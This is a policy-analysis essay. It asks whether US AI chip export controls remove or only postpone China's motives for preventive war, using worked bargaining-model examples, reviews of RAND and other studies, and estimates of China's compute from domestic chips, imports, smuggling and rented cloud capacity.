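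The valley example shows a different difficulty with the Chinese-decline reading, which is that a state that is already weaker has less to gain by fighting now. Suppose China's chance of winning a war is 0.30 and chip denial will reduce it to 0.10 next year. The comparison from the bargaining model is then 0.784 against 0.80, so war just fails to pay, provided the United States makes generous enough concessions in the meantime. If the chance fell from 0.50 to 0.30 instead, the comparison would be 0.588 against 0.60, also just short of war. Even a weak China would therefore have a motive for war if the fall were large enough or the terms Washington offered during it were harsh enough.

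In Copeland's theory, the risk of major war also depends on whether there are two great powers or several. If only the United States and China count as great powers, China could be a candidate to start a major war even though it ranks second. If Japan, India, Russia and the European states count too, China would first need a marked military advantage, which it does not have. The military balance is more favorable to China around Taiwan, where it can concentrate its forces while the United States has to cross an ocean.

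Neither column shows a shift in power close to the one Germany expected in 1914. The main reason to worry about preventive war is therefore the possibility that AI will shift power much further and faster than economic growth could.

### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Both countries have nuclear weapons, which limit how badly a declining state can fare. Fearon, who set out the bargaining model in 1995, argued thirty years later in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AI will not end nuclear powers' ability to destroy each other's cities. To end it, a state would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence against nuclear attack.

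A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. For example, if an attack depended on 1,000 separate steps, each 99.9% reliable, it would fully succeed only about 37% of the time. Fearon also objects that without real tests, the attacker could not trust such reliability estimates. The defender could also use decoys to make the strike harder.

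A state can help protect its nuclear command systems from cyberattack by cutting them off from outside networks and using paper codes for the signals it must send by radio. If an attack did disable those systems, the effect would probably be temporary, so to disarm the state the attacker would still have to destroy its weapons or overthrow its government.

Perfect defence looks harder still. Missiles that change course unpredictably, launched among decoys, could overwhelm even a very good shield. A determined state could also avoid the shield by smuggling small bombs into the attacker's country or sending them into its ports on underwater drones. Fearon notes that Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. He also passes on a suggestion that if AI ever made submarines easy to detect at sea, the nuclear powers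 could move them into lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai.

Fearon then turns to economic growth, the main way AI is supposed to shift power in the long run. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and American wealth has not persuaded the Kim government to stop its nuclear programme. Fearon writes that a conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons was like a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side tends to win. Now it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the issue can outbid a richer opponent.

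Nuclear weapons enter the bargaining model mainly as a much higher cost of war. In the earlier example, South starts with a 0.30 chance of winning. If war cost each side 0.40 of the valley's value instead of 0.10, the left side of the condition would be 0.98 × (1 − 0.40), or 0.59, even if South were certain to win next year. The right side would be 0.30 + 0.40, or 0.70, so no shift in power would be large enough to make war worthwhile. A nuclear war between the United States and China could cost both of them more than whatever they were fighting over, so the real margin should be wider than in this example.

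Fearon's argument applies to both readings. If AI cannot give either the United States or China the power to conquer the other, neither has to fear for its survival if the other takes the lead in AI. He concludes that there is less reason for costly or extreme policies based on the fear of a Chinese lead. This also weakens part of the case for chip denial, because the controls protect the United States against a danger that its own nuclear weapons already limit.

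Fearon's argument has gaps that matter for the Pacific. It applies to states whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike. China's force was small for decades, though the Pentagon counted more than 600 operational warheads in 2024 and expected over 1,000 by 2030. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that is less than vital to its opponent. His example is a Chinese attempt to knock out American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. A power shift might therefore decide who controls Taiwan even if it could not threaten either country's survival. Fearon expects better targeting to favour defenders overall, since an attacker has to cross open ground, but he calls this a guess.

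*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by the think tank IAPS, takes a similar view of nuclear weapons. It argues that nuclear arsenals are hard to neutralise, which makes it less likely that any state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. The review adds that if AI advances over months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. That helps to prevent domination, but China could respond by attacking. A sudden leap could catch China unawares, although IAPS thinks this would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

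### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, a government could go to war because it believed otherwise. Mueller argues that stability depends less on how quickly AGI arrives, or on what it can do, than on what decision-makers expect. He notes that AGI enthusiasts have promised capabilities including offensive power that no other state can resist, invulnerability to nuclear attack and explosive economic growth. A leader who believed these promises might conclude that losing the race would threaten the country's survival. Mueller compares this with the desperation of Japan's leaders in 1941, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss could plausibly feel the same way.

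Brundage argues in another essay in the collection that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

Belief can have this effect because it changes both sides of the calculation. Suppose a war now would cost North a ruinous 0.60 of the valley's value, and North believes that a breakthrough next year will make South certain to win and immune to retaliation. North then expects 0.10 from war and at most 0.02 from peace, so it attacks. If, without a breakthrough, the two states would share the valley according to today's odds, North should attack only if it thinks the breakthrough is at least about 87% likely. If war cost North 0.10, the threshold would be about 15%.

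The lower figure shows why Mueller worries more about limited attacks than about invasions. An attacker would lose little through sabotage, hacking or the murder of a few researchers, especially if nobody could prove who did it. Such an attack would also achieve much less than winning a war, so 15% is too low for this case, but small losses make a poor chance of success easier to accept. A limited attack could then lead to a larger war that neither government had intended.

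Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thinks armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. Beliefs about AI's effects can change faster. Companies raising money have strong reasons to exaggerate what AI will do, and the US government has fairly little influence by comparison. Mueller advises Washington not to oversell AGI's military potential while the US leads an insecure rival. That advice is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" and the Action Plan's goal of unchallenged dominance.

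Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who wrote the collection's opening essay, thinks the danger comes earlier, because the long, ambiguous period before AGI creates the greatest risk of miscalculation. In her view, a faster, more transparent race might be safer because it would give states a common understanding of the risks. If she is right, slowing China down could prolong the period in which neither government knows how far the other has got, a drawback that supporters of denial seldom consider.

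### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. More surprisingly, they find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one, and they repeat this finding in the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The state that is behind may be desperate but unable to stop the leader. The leader would have a new source of strength and would expect to lose its advantage as soon as the rival caught up.

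China would be the declining power while the United States pulled ahead. But once the United States had AGI and China did not, the United States would be at its peak and could only lose ground, so it would become the declining power. A government that was calm about China's slow economic rise might be much less calm about losing a monopoly it had just won. Clark notes that the risk is highest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first.

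In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Mazarr quotes their prediction that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and will act to disable threatening projects. They see the weaker state as the likely attacker, the reverse of Burdette and Demelash's finding.

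The two estimates partly cover different events. Hendrycks et al. count everything from covert interference with an AI system's training to physical damage to its facilities, and they hope the threat will make attacks unnecessary. Burdette and Demelash estimate the chance of war. Frequent sabotage without war would fit both accounts fairly well. They mainly disagree about whether a state will accept falling far behind, and China's conduct so far gives little support to the view that it won't. China has been behind the United States in AI since the controls began and has responded with trade restrictions and investment.

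Mazarr thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, will arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. A state might lead in cyberwarfare but lag in manufacturing, and many scientific advances would take years to test and build into products. Since no single step would bring absolute power, a rival would never face a moment when it had to attack. He also doubts that attacks would work, because he thinks neither country can hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

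Gradual change is less reassuring than Mazarr suggests. Krainin found that slow shifts can also cause war if they go on long enough, because what counts is the total change that leaders expect. An uneven and uncertain path reduces the risk mainly by making that total hard to forecast and giving the state that is behind some hope of recovering. Mazarr accepts that a clear threshold could change leaders' minds, and he would rather prepare for it with mutual restraint and better defences than with threats.

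### Races, sabotage and riding it out

Several RAND papers examine why two states would race at all, leaving aside which one is declining. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries, exactly one of which will develop AGI. Each can proceed at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. The country that develops AGI receives a payoff A, and the other receives a payoff B from adopting it later.

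For illustration, suppose being first is worth 10 (A) and being second is worth 4 (B). If both countries go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first and expects 7. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to three quarters, so it expects 8.5 and the other expects 5.5. Suppose also that the added risk from accelerating lowers a country's own payoff by 1. Each country then does better by accelerating, whether its rival holds back (7.5 against 7) or accelerates (6 against 5.5). Both therefore accelerate and get 6 each, although they would get 7 each if both held back. If A were only 7, accelerating would no longer be worth the added risk, and both would hold back.

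The race and the motive for preventive war therefore both depend on the gap between first and second place. If the second country can adopt AGI quickly and profitably, coming second is a tolerable setback. Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time and any leader to be unsure how long its lead will last. Chip denial is meant to widen the gap, so it raises both the gain from coming first and the loss from coming second. The countries in the model start out identical, so the model leaves out the existing American lead in chips.

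In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as rivals that can sabotage each other. Cooperation would produce the most growth, but if they play only once, each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The rivalry becomes less stable with each of Root's additions, which are "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Repeated play usually helps players cooperate, so its destabilizing effect here recalls Powell's finding that patience can make war more likely. Root finds more room for cooperation when he includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. Economic restriction resembles a mild form of the sabotage in his model, and its prominence since 2022 is at least consistent with his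 result.

The RAND writers who propose a remedy mostly want to make losing the race less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race becomes dangerous when leaders expect the winner to enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends making America's AI industry harder to cripple and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI weapons quickly. In terms of the valley, protecting the industry reduces what the other state can gain by attacking, and the countermeasures reduce how far its breakthrough would shift the odds. The strategy is meant to let the United States survive whether it wins or loses the race, and would neither win the race nor slow it down.

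Such a strategy would calm American fears of decline, but it would do little for Chinese fears unless China could do the same, which would take a great deal of compute. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes a competition with several events, in which a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later. China has the factories, engineers and electricity to compete in the later events, but its chances in most of them also depend on how many chips it can buy, make or rent.

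## What the controls have done to China's computing power

China can get AI computing power by making chips, buying them legally, smuggling them in, or renting time on chips in other countries. American controls have affected these routes differently, and China's total computing power has kept growing since 2022. The controls could still have worked by slowing that growth, delaying it, or lowering the level China will eventually reach.

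The industry's growth rate helps to tell these effects apart. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a dataset from a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the computing power sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a country three years behind the leader would have about a sixteenth of the leader's compute, because 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 is nearly 16. If the controls only delayed China's growth, the ratio between the two countries should therefore stay roughly constant. If they slowed it, the ratio should widen every year. A lower eventual level would show only after the leader's growth had levelled off and China had stopped short of it, which has not happened. It is also impossible to observe how much compute China would have had without the controls.

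Analysts count compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips (released in 2022) that could do the same amount of arithmetic per second. This unit ignores memory and software, which sometimes matter more than arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that the H20 may be better than the H100 for running finished models.

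### Chips made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. These chips will provide about 880,000 H100 equivalents of computing power, under 4% of the roughly 23 million that Nvidia will ship. At the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, the share is 6%.

Epoch based this estimate on how much memory Huawei could get. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor to keep it supplied with data, and HBM is scarcer in China than processors are. About 750,000 of this year's chips use slower memory. Another 430,000 use a stockpile of Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025, 80,000 use other smuggled HBM, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Roughly a third of Huawei's chips this year depend on foreign memory that it could not legally buy today.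 Epoch expects the stockpile to run out before 2027.

Epoch projects that if Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output by that time. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as domestic suppliers could provide would raise this to about 11%, but Epoch considers smuggling on that scale, worth more than $40 billion, implausible. But Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly from a very small base. On optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, although Nvidia's output will presumably keep growing too.

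Even the near-term figures may be too high. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, was reportedly still in trial production of HBM3E, a recent type. Prices also point to a shortage. According to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026), a Russian report relaying Reuters, Chinese AI chip prices rose 20 to 50% in two months. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, while Epoch's value-for-money comparison had assumed about $20,000.

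The processors come mainly from SMIC, which has enough capacity but makes them slowly and with many defects. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 80,000 a month by the end of 2027, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 a month. But Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate by the think tank CNAS that only about 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90% at TSMC. JP Morgan analysts, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, estimate that a finished Huawei processor takes about eight months to make, compared with three for a similar chip at TSMC.

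SMIC fits only half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, Epoch AI does not expect it to get past the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade. Huawei's best chip now does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The first Huawei chip likely to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, is due in late 2028. Epoch expects a lag of three to four years until at least 2030, so the controls seem to have delayed better Chinese chips rather than stopped them. Huawei tries to compensate by linking thousands of weaker chips into one system, which it can power with China's plentiful electricity, but moving data between distant chips can slow the whole system.

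### Imports, smuggling and rented chips

ChinaTalk added up all four routes and reached a total of about 2.8 million H100e.

| Source of compute | Best estimate (H100e) | 90% range | How ChinaTalk estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sales by Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Simulation using reported cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Shipments by Chinese firms |
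| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Simulation using known data centres |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | Sum of the above |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, also came to roughly 2.8 million. This agreement is encouraging, but the newsletter says it is confident only to within a factor of ten.

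Legal imports were once China's main source of computing power. In 2024 China legally received about a million Nvidia chips, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said the company's market share in China has dropped to zero, Tom's Hardware reports.

The decline in imports is partly Beijing's choice and could reverse quickly. By May 2026, Washington had approved the sale of roughly 880,000 AI chips to China. If most were H200s, which do about as much arithmetic as H100s, delivering them all would have added about as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for the year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China's AI Chip Deficit*, 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or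 2029.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s (H100e) had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute inside the country, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made two estimates. The first, about 530,000, starts from the nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips described in indictments and press investigations. Epoch discounted unproven allegations and assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, a guess that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second, about 700,000, multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales.

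Trade records suggest that the flow of smuggled chips into China is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But smuggled chips may be harder to use in big clusters, because Nvidia won't service them.

Estimates of rented computing power are the least certain of any category. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, and the upper figure is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant data centres for large training runs because of connection delays. That seems too dismissive, since the delays that matter most in training are between chips in the same building. The rule that took effect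 in November 2026 targets renting, so these estimates may not hold for much longer.

### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production data that the United States has received about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's estimate for China is similar, at about 1.8 million H100 equivalents, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Including rented chips raises that share to about 14%. The two sources are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took its figures for Nvidia's and Huawei's chips from Epoch.

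The American share rose from 60 to 63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter using Epoch's data. These figures alone don't show that China's share fell, because other countries could have lost the share that America gained. However, Huawei's 880,000 H100e would be under 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026, even before counting the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Unless smuggling has multiplied, China's share of new compute this year must be well below 10%.

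Satellite pictures give a rough check on China's computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used them to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow from the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 141,000 by early 2028, or a little over 1.5 times a year. That is much slower than the growth in world sales, though it is only one site.

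The controls are not the only cause of the widening gap, because American companies are also spending far more. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected the big American cloud companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts about $102 billion. That ratio of about 7.5 to 1 is close to the ratio of 7 to 1 in compute since 2022. Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips, but they would not necessarily have kept pace.

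### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in compute. *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global risks, reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found about the same lead using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests.

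Government evaluators have also found that Chinese models trail American ones, though they do not express the gap in months. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. Heffernan writes that a joint US and British assessment found Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026, significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest American models. These evaluators work for governments with a stake in the result, but they ran their own tests, so their findings are a useful check on public rankings.

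Ordinary users notice less of a difference. On Arena, a website where people pick the better of two anonymous answers, the top American model led the top Chinese one by 39 points in March 2026, which means users would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. The lead was 5 points in February 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has fluctuated since.

Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind for the past year, while American commentators have kept describing China as catching up. If Chinese models remain some months behind as the frontier advances, they are making the same progress later.

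### How a large compute gap produces a small model gap

AI improves through better training methods and better data as well as more compute, so the frontier can move a long way in a year. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute would by itself give a lead of only about 13 months. The sixteenfold figure is larger than the 7 to 1 ratio in Epoch's data, probably because it measures something narrower than all the chips in each country. 80,000 Hours applies the sixteenfold figure to China's total compute, which does not fit Epoch's data.

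Chinese developers can recover about half of those 13 months by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This lets them benefit from American compute without having the chips. The Institute for Progress attributes much of it to deliberate extraction from American systems. When critics accused Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, of such extraction and of training on restricted chips in third countries, China's embassy called the claims entirely unfounded.

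National totals also exaggerate the difference between individual American and Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, under a tenth of ChinaTalk's world total. Much of America's compute runs other companies' services, and a Chinese developer can train a strong model without matching that part. DeepSeek also had a head start. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes how DeepSeek's parent, the investment fund High-Flyer, already owned 1,000 AI chips in 2019 and later built two data centres.

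Test scores don't measure how many people a country can serve, how many experiments its researchers can run, or how many AI agents it can put to work at once. Chinese companies are further behind on some of these than they are on test scores. The six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. If AI adds to national power mainly through widespread use, the gap in compute may matter more than the gap in model performance.

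The gap between Chinese and American models may also be about to widen. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, argues that Chinese companies kept up by using smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, and that Washington and the American AI companies acted against all three in November 2026. If Chinese models are still about six months behind at the end of 2027, these sources probably mattered less than he thinks.

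### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Some analysts think the controls have helped the industry they were supposed to hold back. Liang and Li, in *China's AI chip swarm hits mass scale*, argue that the controls are accelerating China's switch to its own data-centre chips, citing rapid growth in shipments across more than a dozen brands. Nvidia once dominated China's data-centre chip market but has lost it. Deng reported in June 2026, in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, that the two companies were set to dominate it.

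The best argument on this side is that the controls have given Chinese developers a reason to work with Huawei's immature software, which they had little reason to do when they could buy Nvidia's chips. The problems they run into help Huawei improve. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips, according to Inc. Russia. Beijing has added to the pressure by telling new data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese chips, Heffernan notes, citing Reuters.

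However, Huawei's market share can rise while China's supply of compute falls, as would happen if Nvidia left and Huawei filled only half the gap. Much of Huawei's recent growth also depended on foreign components. Epoch AI reports that its main chip in 2025 used processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Leading Chinese companies still train mostly on Nvidia hardware and use Chinese chips mainly to run finished models. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

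China was also trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan set a target of 70% self-sufficiency in core components by 2025. Huawei announced its Ascend AI chips in 2018, and SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips by July 2022. Wang (2026) reports in *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* that the country's output of chips of all kinds rose from 109 billion in 2015 to 484 billion in 2025. That is about 16% a year, but the two figures don't show whether growth sped up after 2022, and most of these chips have nothing to do with AI.

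Even some of China's progress before October 2022 may have been a response to American controls, because Washington put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020.

A better test would compare the chips that the United States restricted with those it left alone. If Chinese output of AI chips has grown faster than output of ordinary chips since 2022, and by a wider margin than before, the controls may have contributed to that growth. Researchers would also have to allow for the worldwide AI boom, which would have raised demand for AI chips anyway. Comparing what happened after each American rule with what happened after each of Beijing's orders to buy Chinese chips could help separate the effects of the two governments' policies.

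Controls on finished chips probably give Huawei customers, while controls on tools and memory make it harder for Huawei to supply them. Rising prices and unmet orders suggest that supply is now a tighter limit than demand. So the controls have probably increased China's determination to replace American chips more than its ability to do so, at least until Chinese companies can make HBM and advanced lithography machines in quantity.

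### The Cold War precedent

The United States and its allies similarly restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards, the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up in military uses of integrated circuits faster than expected. In a later case, a Japanese company and a Norwegian one sold the Soviets machinery for making quieter submarine propellers.

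CoCom therefore seems to have delayed Soviet progress, and Mountain's lead is close to the three or four years by which Huawei's chips now trail Nvidia's. But the study argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy was bad at absorbing and spreading the technology it did obtain. China is much better at this, so a similar delay might not last as long. On the other hand, the Soviets never faced a technology in which the leader's capacity grew 2.5-fold every year, and at that rate even a short delay can leave a country with a small fraction of its rival's compute.

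### Lower, slower or later

China's usable compute has been growing more slowly than America's, especially since 2025. The quality of its chips and models looks more like a delay, because both have trailed America's by a fairly steady amount of time. No measure yet shows that China will end up at a lower level. The limit on SMIC's manufacturing comes closest, but it would be permanent only if China never found a substitute for extreme ultraviolet lithography.

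| Measure | Latest estimate | Trend | Effect it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output | 880,000 H100e in 2026, under 4% of Nvidia's | Could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 without foreign memory | Slower, perhaps followed by a late, steep climb |
| Performance of Chinese chips | Three to four years behind | Steady lag until at least 2030 | Later |
| SMIC's manufacturing | About half TSMC's transistor density | Stuck near 5 nanometres this decade | Slower; lower if no substitute appears |
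| Legal imports | 460,000 H100e in total | Close to zero, but either government could reverse this | Slower |
| Smuggling | 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Rose in 2025, unclear since | Offsets part of the slowing |
| Renting abroad | About 1 million H100e, possibly far more | Unknown; new limits from November 2026 | Offsets part of the slowing |
| Share of world compute | About 10% since 2022, without rented chips | Probably falling as the American share rises | Slower, partly because American firms spend more |
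| Best models | About six and a half months behind | Always some months behind, with fluctuations | Later |

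## Whether chip denial removes the motive for force or postpones it

China's compute is growing more slowly than it would in an open market, and its best chips and models arrive later, but no measure yet shows that the level it will eventually reach is lower. These effects change different terms in the condition for war in the river valley example. Let North stand for the United States, a declining power that controls the machines South needs. South's chance of winning a war is 0.30 now and will be 0.60 next year, each side loses 0.10 by fighting, and the discount factor δ is 0.98. From next year, South could use the threat of war to secure a share worth 0.49 today. North would concede at most 0.40 to avoid war, so it attacks now.

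| What denial does to South | Left side | Right side | Does North still attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: jump to 0.60 next year | 0.49 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Lowers the ceiling to 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.40 | No |
| Spreads the rise over six years | 0.44 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Spreads the rise over twelve years | 0.39 | 0.40 | No |
| Postpones the jump by ten years | 0.49 in the tenth year | 0.40 | Yes, ten years later |
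| Cuts South's chance to 0.20 now, with the same jump to 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Yes, with more to gain |
| Postpones the jump while the cost of war rises to 0.15 each | 0.44 | 0.45 | No |

### Lowering the ceiling

If South can never rise above 0.45, it can offer North enough to keep the peace, and North's motive for force disappears permanently. Any ceiling below about 0.51 has the same effect, so denial needs to prevent only a little under a third of the expected 30-point rise.

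South's strength also comes from its shipyards, missiles, engineers and population, which chip controls hardly affect. If AI chips accounted for a quarter of the expected rise, even a complete and permanent ban would leave South's ceiling at 0.525, and North would still attack (0.417 against 0.40). If the ban were only half effective, chips would have to account for more than 60% of the rise for it to prevent an attack. So denial can remove a motive for war only if the underlying fear is mainly about AI, and it does little to ease fears about China's factories and navy.

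Lowering the ceiling below 0.51 also does nothing more to reduce North's temptation to attack. Pushing South down from 0.45 to 0.35 would improve North's terms in later bargaining and give South more to fear, but it would not prevent any war that North would otherwise have started. Sullivan's aim of "as large of a lead as possible" does not include a point like 0.51 at which to stop.

### Slowing the climb

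Slowing South's rise works because South can make concessions every year while it is still weak. These concessions are not large enough if the rise takes six years, but just large enough if it takes twelve.

In the six-year case, South's chance of winning rises by five percentage points a year, and by the third year North's odds have fallen so far that war is no longer worthwhile (0.46 against 0.50). A gradual rise is therefore most dangerous at the beginning, when leaders first see where the trend is heading. Washington may already have passed that point with China's economic growth, though not with AI.

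Slowing a rising state slightly can be enough to keep the peace if its rise is already slow. In the earlier example, South rises from 0.30 to 0.90 over thirty years, at two points a year. This can cause war under Krainin's result, because the left side of the comparison is 0.44 and the right side is 0.40. If denial slows South to one and a half points a year, so that it takes forty years to reach 0.90, the left side falls to 0.36 and peace holds. Turning a one-year jump into a six-year climb slows South far more but still does not prevent war. China's rise so far looks more like the thirty-year case, which is the best argument that modest controls could help to keep the peace.

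*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post about Debs and Monteiro's argument on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, makes a similar distinction. The Japanese and German economies grew quickly relative to the American one in the 1980s, but Washington never treated them as security threats because the shifts were mild and neither country built a powerful military. A decision by Iran to build nuclear weapons would transform its relationship with the United States even if its economy were shrinking. Japan and Germany were also American allies that hosted American troops, so the comparison somewhat understates how threatening gradual growth can be. Still, it suggests that Washington would fear a sudden Chinese breakthrough in AI more than another decade of ordinary growth.

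### Postponing the jump

If denial delays the same jump by ten years, South's chance of winning stays at 0.30 until then, and the two states can divide the valley peacefully. In the tenth year, North is again one year away from a jump to 0.60. It compares 0.49 with 0.40, as it would have at the start, and attacks.

Postponing war for a decade is still worth something. War now would destroy 10 of the valley's total value of 50. Discounted to today, the same war ten years later would destroy only about 8.2, so postponement saves the two countries a little less than two years' yield.

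Postponement is worth much more if South's rise might fail for other reasons. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that South's growth stalls for good, through a banking crisis, a falling birth rate or bad government. Over ten years, the chance of a stall is about 40%, and in those cases North never has to decide whether to use force. Waiting has worked fairly well against rivals whose problems were mostly internal, and forecasts of overtaking have failed before. Many Americans in the late 1980s expected Japan to become the world's leading economy, but its long stagnation began soon afterwards. China's economy has lost ground to America's at market exchange rates since 2021.

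But the same argument applies to the controller. North could have its own crisis during those ten years and would then face the jump with worse odds than it has today.

### Weakening a rival only for now

Denial can also make the later shift in power larger. Suppose it reduces South's chance of winning to 0.20 today, but South still reaches 0.60 next year because it finds a substitute for the machines North withheld. North can now expect 35 from war instead of 30, while the most it can get from peace is still 25.5. To close the gap, South would have to hand over nine and a half years' yield immediately, compared with four and a half before. If South rose gradually instead, the rise would have to take about twenty-six years, rather than twelve, for its concessions to prevent war.

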